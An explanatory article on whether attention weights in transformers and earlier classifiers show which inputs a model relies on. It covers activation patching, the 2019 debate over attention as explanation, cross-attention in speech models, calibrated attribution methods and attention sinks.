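# Whether attention in transformer layers shows which inputs a model relies on

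## What attention computes and what it means to rely on an input

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, most often text, by moving information between positions in the sequence. Attention is the operation that moves this information. Nearly all large language models are transformers. They take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and output a probability for every token that could come next. For each pair of positions, attention computes a number between 0 and 1 called the attention weight. Anyone with access to the model's internals can draw these weights as a heat map over the words of a sentence.

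The formula for attention does not by itself show that a word matters to the answer when a model attends strongly to it. Many readers made that inference because attention maps look like explanations. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation and suggested, as a side benefit, that attention "could yield more interpretable models". Kadem and Zheng recount in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) that a table of weights between words resembles the way people read, and that early studies found patterns linking verbs to their objects and pronouns to the people they stood for.

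### One attention head, step by step

The next word after "The keys to the cabinet" should be "are", because the subject, "keys", is plural, although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. People sometimes make the verb agree with the nearer noun instead, an error known as agreement attraction, which *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) describes. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses the same phrase to explain how researchers have tested language models on agreement since 2016. The task is difficult for a model because it predicts the verb from the position of "cabinet", while the subject that determines the verb's number is three positions earlier, assuming one token per word.

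Each position has a vector, called the residual stream, that starts as a learned vector for the token. Each layer adds its output to this vector. A layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel and a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Only the heads can move information between positions, such as the fact that "keys" is plural to the position of "cabinet".

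For a position $i$ with residual vector $x_i$, a head multiplies $x_i$ by a learned matrix to get a query vector $q_i$. For every position $j$ up to and including $i$, it multiplies $x_j$ by a second matrix to get a key vector $k_j$, and by a third matrix, $W_V$, to get a value vector $v_j$. (Key vectors have nothing to do with the word "keys" in the example.) The dot product of $q_i$ and $k_j$ is a score for how well position $j$ matches the query. The head divides the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, 64 in the original model. Without this step the scores would tend to grow with $d_k$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores slow down learning. A softmax then exponentiates each score and divides it by the total, which gives the attention weights:

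$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

The weights from one position are all positive and sum to 1. A head with nothing to contribute must therefore still put its weight somewhere, and much of it often lands on the first token, a so-called attention sink. The output of the head at position $i$ is a weighted sum of value vectors, which an output matrix $W_O$ converts back to the size of the residual stream:

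$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j$$

The model adds $o_i$ to $x_i$, together with the outputs of the other heads in the layer.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) separates this formula into two parts. The query and key matrices determine which positions a head attends to. The value and output matrices act only as the product $W_O W_V$, which determines what the head copies from those positions and how it transforms what it copies. If we run the model once to record the attention weights and again with those weights frozen, the second run still computes what the heads copy, but not which positions they attend to. A heat map shows only the first part. If $W_O W_V$ shrinks the vector at "cabinet" to almost nothing, or sends it in a direction that doesn't affect the verb, a weight of 0.7 on "cabinet"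 has little or no effect on the choice between "are" and "is".

Attention weights also apply to positions rather than words. By the middle of the network, the residual stream at "cabinet" holds the sum of everything earlier layers have added there, and Elhage and colleagues observe that some of its directions often hold information about other tokens. An early head may already have copied the plural number of "keys" to that position. A later head that attends to "cabinet" could then pick up the number of "keys", and its attention map would not show this.

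### From the head to the verb

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix, which has one vector $u$ for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit, and a last softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Leaving aside a rescaling step before the unembedding, each logit is a sum because the residual stream is a sum, with one term for each head, one for each feed-forward network and one for the original token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out this decomposition in full. For the example, the useful quantity is the logit difference, which is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". It is positive when the model gives "are" the higher probability, and it equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

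The part of the logit difference that one head adds directly by attending from "cabinet" to position $j$ is $a_{ij}\,(u_{\text{are}} - u_{\text{is}}) \cdot W_O W_V x_j$, the attention weight times a number that depends on what the head copies. With invented figures:

| Word | Attention weight | Push towards "are" per unit of weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| keys | 0.15 | +4.0 | +0.60 |
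| to | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| cabinet | 0.70 | −0.2 | −0.14 |

The head adds +0.46 in favour of "are". If changing "keys" to "key" turns +4.0 into −4.0 and leaves the weights unchanged, the total drops by 1.20 to −0.74, and the head now favours "is". If changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" instead turns −0.2 into +0.2, the total rises by only 0.28 to +0.74, and the head still favours "are". "Cabinet" has nearly five times the attention weight of "keys" but less than a quarter of its effect. In a real model, the swap would also alter the queries, the key vectors and everything in later layers, so its effect can't be calculated from a table like this one and has to be measured by running the model again.

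### Activity and reliance

Activity is anything observable in a normal run, including large attention weights, large head outputs, and the contributions in the last column above, which later layers may cancel or amplify. Reliance is the change in the model's answer when someone alters an input word, a link between two positions, a head, or a set of directions inside the model. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) place activity on the observational rung of computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder and reliance on the higher, interventional rung. Observation can show that attention to "cabinet" goes along with the answer "are", but an intervention is needed to show that changing something changes the answer.

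Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, swapped the number of the subject in generated sentences, as in changing "keys" to "key". They measured the effect as the relative change in the ratio between the probabilities of the wrong and the right verb form. In GPT-2, a family of early OpenAI language models, the average effect was between 1,000 and 5,000 when the verb directly followed its subject. For a single sentence, an effect of 1,000 would be a shift of about 6.9 in logit difference. The effect was smaller when a prepositional phrase such as "to the cabinet" came in between, but the models still clearly relied on the subject. To find which parts of the model were responsible, they left the sentence unchanged and set one neuron at a time to the value it takes when the subject has the other number. The effects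 formed a clear profile across the layers for neurons, but the same method gave no consistent, interpretable result for attention heads.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) later found such a head in another model, Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters. The paper traces subject-verb agreement and identifies head 7 in layer 13 as the one that transports the number of the subject. It also tested what heads contribute when the subject position attends to itself. On sentences with a prepositional phrase, replacing those contributions with their average over the dataset lowered the model's margin for the correct verb only from 3.48 to 3.43, so the answer hardly depends on them, whatever their attention weights.

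### Necessity and sufficiency

A component can matter to an answer in two ways. It is necessary if removing it harms the answer, and sufficient if inserting it produces the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, match each property to a direction of copying. To test whether a head is necessary for "are", one runs the model on "The keys to the cabinet" but overwrites the head's output with the output it had on "The key to the cabinet", and checks whether the preference for "are" disappears. To test sufficiency, one runs the model on the singular sentence, inserts the head's output from the plural one, and checks whether "are" now wins. (Researchers call this kind of copying activation patching.)

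The two tests can disagree. Suppose two heads each bring the plural to the last position and either would be enough. Removing one changes nothing, so a test of necessity misses both, but inserting either one into the singular run produces "are". If the verb requires both heads, removing either breaks the answer, and inserting either alone has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda describe these cases as OR and AND gates, and real models contain something like both. Some heads do little in a normal run but compensate when another head fails. In one study they cite, such backups restored about 70% of the lost effect, so the remaining drop understated the original component's contribution.

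An attention link that is necessary in one model may not be necessary in another that behaves the same way. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) includes a small experiment on subject-verb agreement, in which a two-layer model with one head per layer was trained on template sentences four times from different random starting points. All four versions chose the right verb more than 99% of the time. In three of them, masking the attention link between subject and verb in the second layer cut accuracy to about 50%, which is chance. In the fourth, part of the information passed through the first layer, and accuracy collapsed only when the link was masked in both layers.

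Joshi and colleagues object to the word "necessary" for such results. They argue that patching shows that an intervention is enough to shift the output on average, whereas necessity concerns what would have happened on a particular input without the component, which requires stating exactly what stays fixed. They still recommend testing in both directions in practice. The weaker sense of the word seems harmless for an experiment on a stated set of prompts with a stated replacement. It becomes misleading when writers omit those conditions and call a head "the" mechanism for agreement.

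### Why reliance is relative

Reliance can be measured only for a chosen task, measure and replacement, so those choices are part of the result. Replacing "keys" with "key" tests whether the model uses the subject's number. Replacing "keys" with "doors" keeps the plural, so the logit difference between "are" and "is" should barely move, and someone who ran only that test might conclude that the model ignores the subject. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that handle the landmark, while copying them from an Italian version of the prompt locates those that track the language. Setting a head's output to zero is also a replacement, though a rather arbitrary one, since zero has no special meaning inside the model.

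The choice of measure matters as much. If an intervention lowers the logit difference from +3 to +1, the model still prefers "are", so its accuracy has not changed, but the probability of "are", considering only the two verbs, has fallen from 95% to 73%. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting value. They prefer the logit difference, which also ignores heads that raise "are" and "is" equally, for instance because they signal that some verb comes next. Those heads could be essential for predicting a verb at all. The logit difference can also mislead when an intervention damages the model indiscriminately, because making the model less confident in a wrong answer looks like an improvement.

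A measured effect also depends on the state of the rest of the model. If replacing a head's output moves the logit difference by 0.5, the same replacement may move it by a different amount after an earlier head has changed. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that altering one component at a time generally cannot determine whether the effect will stay the same. The paper also tests this directly on two connected heads in the smallest GPT-2 model. The later head's effect changed by a median of only 2.6% of its typical size, a finding the paper treats as exploratory.

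### Reading a map as an explanation

Suppose a model writes "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", and the attention map for one head shows a weight of 0.70 on "cabinet". The nearby singular noun may have misled the model. Alternatively, the head may copy nothing important from "cabinet", and the error may have arisen because another head failed to carry over the plural from "keys". The map would be the same in both cases, but anyone repairing the model would need to know which explanation was correct.

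The inputs that receive the most attention can differ from those a trained model relies on. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) examines a transformer trained on a number theory problem, whose input is a numbered list of coefficients. Positions 11 and 13 received the most attention across all layers. But when the study replaced activations one position at a time, position 31 had the largest effect, despite near-zero attention in the head that the paper tabulates. Position 13 came second, and position 11 was not in the top ten. Attention did correctly indicate the broader pattern that prime-numbered positions matter. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) sorts heads by their attention patterns and labels some of them "subject-anchors", but warns that these heads may simply attend to the first token or to a proper noun and have nothing to do with agreement.

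Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They attributed this more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

An attention map sometimes correctly shows which inputs a head relies on. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) recorded where certain influential heads in the language model Qwen3-14B attended, then tested separately whether their effect depended on attending to those positions. It blocked each head from attending to them, left every other head alone, and compared the damage with that from blocking the same number of comparable tokens elsewhere. The effect did depend on what the heads attended to, but the blocking experiment was needed to establish this.

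## How well attention weights track the inputs that matter

In 2019 three papers tested whether the words with the largest attention weights are the ones a text classifier relies on. They reached different conclusions, and researchers who study transformers still cite all three. Most of the classifiers were recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and update a hidden state, a vector that summarises the text so far. The dispute centred on the bidirectional LSTM, which processes the text in both directions and produces one hidden state per word. A single attention layer then gives each hidden state a weight, and the model classifies the text from the weighted sum. Such a model has one set of attention weights, just before the output, whereas a large transformer has hundreds of attention heads spread over dozens of layers.

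### Comparing attention with other measures

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) set two requirements for attention weights that explain a decision. The weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and a very different set of weights should lead to a different decision. They tested both requirements on film reviews, news articles, tweets, hospital records, question answering and pairs of sentences.

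For the first requirement, they used two other measures. The gradient, computed with the attention weights held fixed, is the rate at which the output changes when a word's input changes slightly. Leave-one-out measures how far the output moves when the word is deleted. They compared rankings of the words using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. A τ of 0.4 means that two rankings agree on the order of 70% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

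On single sentences from film reviews, attention agreed with gradients at an average τ of about 0.4 and with leave-one-out at about 0.34. On newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, the averages were between 0.05 and 0.14. Agreement was much higher in a simpler model without a recurrent network, where each hidden state depends only on its own word. In that model, τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 on the classification tasks. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network caused the low agreement, because it lets every hidden state take in information from the whole text, while a heat map shows each weight over a single word.

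A long review contains many irrelevant words, which lower Kendall's τ because their order is close to random under any measure. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this but pointed out that the noise should affect all the comparisons equally. Gradients and leave-one-out still agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by 0.2 or more on average. Jain and Wallace also warned that neither gradients nor leave-one-out is a ground truth.

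### Changing the weights

Jain and Wallace tested whether changing a trained model's attention weights, while keeping its hidden states fixed, would change its output. In one experiment, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For many inputs, the output barely changed, even when one word had originally received most of the weight. In another, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the predicted probabilities by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They often found weights that differed from the originals by nearly the maximum possible amount.

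In one negative film review, the trained model gave a large weight to "waste". A search for alternative weights found a set that emphasized "was" instead, yet the model's output stayed at 0.01, strongly negative. A heat map of the second set would suggest, implausibly, that the model judged the review by the word "was". The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital records. When the model predicted diabetes, moving the weights did change the output, probably because a few words are decisive and the model needs to attend to them.

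Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, independently tested whether attention weights correctly rank the importance of the hidden states that the attention layer receives. This is a more modest question than whether the weights identify important words in the original text. Serrano and Smith set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the classifier changed its decision. The classifiers sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible answers. Some applied attention first to words within sentences and then to sentences, and the test applied to the last attention layer.

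Removing the largest attention weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. On questions from Yahoo Answers, 8.7% of decisions changed only when Serrano and Smith removed the largest weight, and 1.3% changed only when they removed the random one. But in 84% to 90% of cases across the four datasets, neither removal changed the decision. This was so even though the models often attended to ten sentences or fewer. A question about sport, for example, may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it.

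They then removed weights one after another, from largest to smallest, until the decision changed, and compared this with removing them in order of the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. A good ranking should put the decisive items first and so need few removals. In ten of the 16 models with a recurrent or convolutional encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order on more than half of the test documents. In all 16, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In many recurrent models, the decision didn't change until most of the items were gone.

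Serrano and Smith also varied how far information could spread before it reached the attention layer. Convolutional encoders, which combine each word only with its near neighbours, needed fewer removals than recurrent ones. Models with no encoder needed far fewer still, and there attention ranked the items about as well as gradients or better. Both this study and Jain and Wallace's results with their simpler model found that attention became a worse guide as the model mixed more information between positions before attending.

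Serrano and Smith called attention a noisy predictor of importance. They found that when only one of two removals mattered, it was usually the one with the larger weight. Kadem and Zheng count these findings among the reasons researchers moved from reading attention weights to intervening on heads. They also write that removing low-attention tokens sometimes caused catastrophic failures, which is a stronger claim than Serrano and Smith made.

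### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations with gradients but not the argument from alternative weights. A trained attention layer computes its weights from the hidden states, and it is trained together with the part of the model that produces those states. Jain and Wallace had instead searched for new weights separately for each text, without computing them from the hidden states. Since a film review in their data has 179 words on average and the output is a single number, many sets of 179 weights give the same result. The existence of such weights doesn't mean that any trained model would produce them. Jain and Wallace had themselves conceded that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights.

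Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the classifiers needed attention by training versions that gave every word the same weight. On the two news tasks, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) fell by less than 0.01. They dropped both tasks from the later tests because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so the learned weights contributed something there. They also retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary without adversarial training. For hospital records that did not indicate diabetes, the weights differed considerably between runs, which made the alternative weights found for those records less remarkable.

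Another test took the weights out of the recurrent model and gave them to a much simpler one that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. If the weights were arbitrary, they should be of no use to a different model. The F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
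| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Trained recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial recurrent model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model worked better with weights from the trained recurrent model than with weights it learned itself, so the recurrent model's weights do contain information about which words matter for the task. But this result doesn't show that the recurrent model relied on those words in the way the heat map suggests. The weight on "waste" could help any model that classifies film reviews, even if the recurrent model had already spread the negative signal over the neighbouring hidden states.

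The last row of the table comes from a stricter version of the adversarial search. Instead of choosing new weights for each text, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to give the same predictions as the original with different attention. For each text, training minimised

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b)$$

where $\hat{y}$ stands for the predictions and $\alpha$ for the attention weights of the adversarial model $a$ and the original model $b$. TVD, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the predictions are, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, how far apart the weights are. A larger $\lambda$ rewards more different weights. On all four tasks they found models that classified as well as the originals with clearly different attention, at an average divergence of 0.41 to 0.51 on a scale that ends at about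 0.69. The differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found, and adversarial weights mostly performed badly in the simple model. Still, Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that alternative weights do exist for some tasks and that this should give pause to anyone looking for the one true explanation.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Part of the disagreement was about what an explanation is for. An explanation is plausible if people find it a convincing reason for the decision, and faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached the decision. A heat map that highlights "waste" in a negative review is plausible to readers whether or not the model relied on that word. If the model has learned that reviews containing "minutes" tend to be negative, a faithful explanation would highlight "minutes", which readers would probably find odd.

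People have to judge plausibility, and neither Jain and Wallace nor Wiegreffe and Pinter asked any to do so. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that several different explanations of one decision can all be plausible, so the existence of alternative weights doesn't count against attention as a plausible explanation. Jain and Wallace were asking about faithfulness, which they described as whether the weights indicate why the model made its prediction. Reliance is also a question of faithfulness, since an input that looks relevant to a reader may have no effect on the answer. Heat maps are risky because they often look plausible, which gives readers little reason to test them.

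Later studies of similar classifiers found that the results depend on design choices. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) found that adding a second training task, predicting masked words, made it harder to find different attention weights that left the predictions unchanged. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) estimated how much information each hidden state carries about the model's output, then compared the ranking by information with the ranking by attention weight. The two rankings agreed best in a bidirectional LSTM with additive attention, which computes its scores with a small neural network. Agreement tended to be worse with dot-product attention, the kind transformers use. However, the dot-product version had no query vector in the classification tasks, so this result may not apply to transformers.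 When several weights were nearly equal, their order was a poor guide to how much information the hidden states carried.

### Attention and patching effects in a transformer

Attention heat maps are harder to interpret in a transformer because information passes through many attention layers. According to *LLMs Explain't* (2026), the usual reading assumes that the vector at each position still represents the input word there, and that attention weights follow the flow of meaningful content. The second assumption can fail even within one head, because the value vectors may be small or nearly cancel each other. *Contribution Weights* (2026) combines each attention weight with the size and direction of its value vector, and finds the critical tokens in causal tests more reliably than measures based on attention alone.

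In the number theory transformer described earlier, from *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, the attention a position received did not always match its effect on the output. The model sorts elliptic curves into two classes. Copying the activation at position 31 from a curve of one class into the run on a curve of the other closed 3.4% of the gap in logit difference, although the head that the paper tabulates gave that position an attention weight below 0.01. The same head gave 0.101 to position 11, where copying the activation closed less than 1% of the gap, and 0.095 to position 13, where it closed 3.1%.

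This comparison is limited because the network has eight heads and the patching effect covers everything that leaves a position, so another head might transmit the information from position 31. The largest effects are also small and close together, so their exact order isn't strong evidence. The preference for prime-numbered positions was much more stable. Across 50 trained versions of the network, 198 of the 200 first-layer heads gave prime positions more attention on average than composite ones. This makes mathematical sense because the coefficients at prime positions determine all the others.

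### Raising attention to function words

If attention to a word is what makes it useful, then giving the word more attention should change how well the model works. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested this on function words, which for them included articles, common prepositions and punctuation marks. They started from the idea that such tokens might act as relays that carry context across a clause. Their method, Relay-Aware Attention, adds a bias to the attention scores before the softmax:

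$$a'_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij} + B_j)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im} + B_m)}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the ordinary score, and the bias $B_j$ is a constant $\delta$ if token $j$ is a function token and 0 otherwise. Dangal and Shakya applied the same bias in every head of every layer and tried values of $\delta$ up to 2. At $\delta = 2$, average attention to function tokens five positions back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B, from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B, from 0.0112 to 0.0139.

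The bias produced no significant improvement in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B at any distance. In OPT-1.3B, it improved results by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and worsened them by 0.3 points at 40 to 90, which the paper summarises as a net effect of about zero. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, it worsened results by up to 5 points. The paper concludes that average attention describes what a model is doing but doesn't determine how well it uses context, and that function words contribute through what the model has computed at their positions.

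The experiment supports that conclusion less firmly than Dangal and Shakya suggest. The largest model has 3.2 billion parameters, and both LLaMA results come from only two random seeds. Their check that attention had moved covered only a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90, where the softmax may have absorbed the bias. What the percentage points measure is also unclear. Dangal and Shakya report them as changes in "degradation", which they define as the fall in attention with distance, and they describe no separate measure of the model's predictions in the biasing experiment. If the percentage points measure only attention, a null result would not show that the predictions stayed the same.

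A second experiment measured retrieval directly. Each prompt stated four facts about people with invented names, then gave a cue, and the model succeeded if it ranked the right name above the other three. Chance was about 25%. With 80 tokens between the fact and the cue, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Dangal and Shakya take this as their best evidence that the fall in attention doesn't predict retrieval. But attention falls more steeply with distance in LLaMA-3.2-1B than in OPT-1.3B, so the model whose attention fell less also retrieved more, as one would expect if attention mattered.

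The comparison within each model fits that view less well. As the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, success rose from 36% to 84% in OPT-1.3B and from 35.5% to 58.5% in LLaMA-3.2-1B, while average attention fell. But the greater distance also put more space between the competing facts, which may have made them easier to tell apart. The question has some practical importance because several methods save memory by discarding the tokens that have received the least attention so far. If a token can receive little attention and still have a large effect, these methods can discard tokens the model still needs.

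### Averaged attention in speech models

Speech recognition provides better evidence that attention weights track the inputs that matter. In a speech-to-text model, an encoder converts the audio into a sequence of vectors, and a decoder generates the text one token at a time. The decoder uses the encoder's vectors through cross-attention, which works like the attention described earlier except that the queries come from the text and the keys and values come from the audio. Developers use the cross-attention weights to estimate when each word was spoken.

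Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, tested whether cross-attention weights show which parts of the audio matter. They masked random parts of the input 20,000 times and measured how much each masking changed the probabilities for the next token. From this they built saliency maps, which score every moment of the audio by its influence on each token. They correlated these maps with cross-attention in three models, one that transcribes English and two that transcribe and translate between English and Italian.

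Single heads were unreliable. In the English model, the 48 cross-attention heads had correlations with the saliency map ranging from −0.02 to 0.52. Averaging the eight heads of the last layer raised the correlation to 0.59, and averaging all layers gave 0.58. In the two multilingual models, the average over all heads and layers correlated at 0.49 to 0.63, depending on the task and language. Different heads seem to have different errors, which partly cancel in the average and leave the signal they share.

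Papi and colleagues describe this as cross-attention accounting for 49% to 63% of input relevance, but those percentages are the correlations themselves. Squaring them gives the share of variance explained, which is 24% to 40%. Papi and colleagues also compared cross-attention with saliency computed on the encoder's output, which removes the effect of mixing inside the encoder. The correlations rose to between 0.52 and 0.75. Some of the mismatch with the audio therefore came from the encoder, but a good part remained even for the vectors that the decoder attends to directly.

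Researchers also removed the parts of the audio that each method ranked highest and measured how quickly the transcription deteriorated. A higher score means the method was better at finding the parts the model needed. In the English model, cross-attention scored 41.2. The saliency map scored 52.9 when reduced to one value per moment, and 91.3 when it could also distinguish between sound frequencies, which cross-attention can't do. Cross-attention's approximate map may be good enough for word timing, and it takes almost no extra computation. Computing the saliency maps for the smallest model took about 27 hours on one graphics processor. Transcribing the same recordings took two and a half minutes and produced the attention weights along the way.

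### Fitting a coefficient to each head

Averaging attention across heads treats every head as equally informative. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) shows a case where this goes wrong. The language model Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about Neil Rackers' shortest field goal, using a report of an American football game. Its answer mentioned distances of 27, 21 and 25 yards. Head 4 in layer 19 attended strongly to those three numbers in the report, but two other heads attended to apparently unrelated words. The word with the highest average attention over all heads had no obvious connection to the answer.

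Their method, AT2, learns one coefficient for each head. The score for a piece of the input $s$ is

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to $s$, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the coefficient for that head. To find the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and removed a random half of the input tokens 32 times in each, by blocking attention to those tokens in every layer and head. After each removal they recorded the probability of the model's original answer. They then adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlated as closely as possible with the recorded probabilities (on a logit scale).

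An invented example with three heads and two sentences shows why this can work when an average fails:

| Sentence | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Average attention | Loss when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 2.4 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.4 |

The last column is the drop in the log-probability of the answer. B has a higher average than A, but removing A causes a drop six times as large. If head 1 gets a coefficient of 4 and the others get 0, the scores are 2.4 and 0.4, which equal the measured drops. Other coefficients would fit these two rows equally well, so the method needs many examples to identify the informative heads.

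In the earlier example with "keys" and "cabinet", each head added to the answer its attention weight times a number that depended on what it copied. An attention map omits that number. If a head does much the same thing on most inputs, as one that copies names or figures from the text might, a single coefficient for that head can replace the number. A head that mostly attends to the first token or to punctuation can get a coefficient near zero, so its large weights don't distort the result.

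AT2 predicted the effect of removing parts of the input about as well as methods that test many new removals for every answer, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention predicted these effects poorly. Training took about as much computation as 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new answer then took less than half the time of a single run. Coefficients learned on general instructions worked about as well as those learned on the task itself, so a head's usefulness seems fairly stable across these tasks.

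Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, extended the idea to models that reason about images. They divided each image into regions, blocked attention to random sets of regions, and fitted one coefficient per head to predict how far the probability of each reasoning step would fall. In Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the predicted effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, compared with 0.40 for average attention. Random scores reached 0.31 rather than the expected value near zero, so the differences between the methods are more informative than the values themselves. Removing the five regions with the highest predicted effect lowered the log-probability by 1.00, compared with 0.29 for the five with the highest average attention. More complex neural networks predicted the effects no better than the linear formula.

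These methods recover a faithful signal from attention because they calibrate it against interventions, so their success doesn't show that unadjusted weights are faithful. A large coefficient doesn't prove that a head carries the information, because the head may only attend to the same places as another head that does. A fixed coefficient also can't represent a head whose contribution changes sign with the content, such as one that favours "are" after "keys" and "is" after "key". Finally, a sum of separate scores can't represent redundancy between inputs. When two sentences contain the same fact, removing one may have no effect unless the other is removed too.

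The calibration can also fail on new material. When Kang and colleagues trained on one type of task and tested on another, the rank correlation fell from 0.70–0.74 to 0.53–0.65, though training on a mixture of tasks restored it. They had trained only on examples that the model answered correctly. On reasoning that led to a wrong answer, the predictions became less accurate after about a fifth of the steps, which makes the estimates less reliable for finding the cause of an error.

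## Attention sinks and heads that add almost nothing

The first token of a text often acts as an attention sink, drawing much of the attention whatever that token is. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, show this in Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, with the input "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." In layer 24, several heads put a large share of their attention on a marker that starts every input, regardless of its content. Often the marker and the rest of the text both add almost nothing to these heads' output, although a heat map would suggest that the heads base their output on the marker.

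### Why a head needs a sink

A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so it can't attend to nothing, and a weighted average of ordinary value vectors is rarely zero. Making those vectors cancel out would take a different balance of weights for every text. A simpler way for the head to add almost nothing is to give nearly all its weight to one position whose value vector is close to zero. Trained models seem to do this. In Llama 3.1-8B, the value vectors of the opening marker are much shorter on average than those of other tokens.

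The opening marker works well as a sink because every later position can attend to it. Its vectors are also the same in every text, since nothing comes before it. Guo and colleagues note that any token, not just a special marker, can become a sink by coming first, and that in Llama 2 a delimiter such as a full stop can also be a sink.

To see how sinks develop, Guo and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with a single head on sequences of characters. Most characters depended only on the one before, a pattern the feed-forward network could learn alone. But after any of three trigger characters, the model had to repeat the character before the trigger, which required attention. After training, the head attended to the preceding character at triggers and to the first token everywhere else. Setting the head's output to zero made the copying worse than random guessing but didn't affect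 the other predictions.

Large attention weights and small value vectors reinforce each other during training. When the first token has a small value vector, attending to it adds little to the head's output, so training raises its attention scores at positions where the head isn't needed. Once the weights there are large, what remains of the value vector disturbs many predictions, so training shrinks it further. Guo and colleagues proved both effects in a simplified model and observed the same pattern during the training of OLMo-7B, an open language model.

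### Weight times length

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring what a head takes from a position by the length of the vector it adds:

$$c_{ij} = \lVert a_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j \rVert = a_{ij}\, \lVert W_O W_V x_j \rVert$$

This is the attention weight times the length of the transformed value vector (their version also includes a bias term).

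Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT, an early Google transformer that predicts masked words, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's input contains a separator token after each paragraph, and many heads attend to it strongly. Earlier work found that changing these weights hardly affected BERT's predictions, and suggested that attending to the separator lets a head add almost nothing. They found that the separator contributed little, because its vectors were short where its weights were large. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

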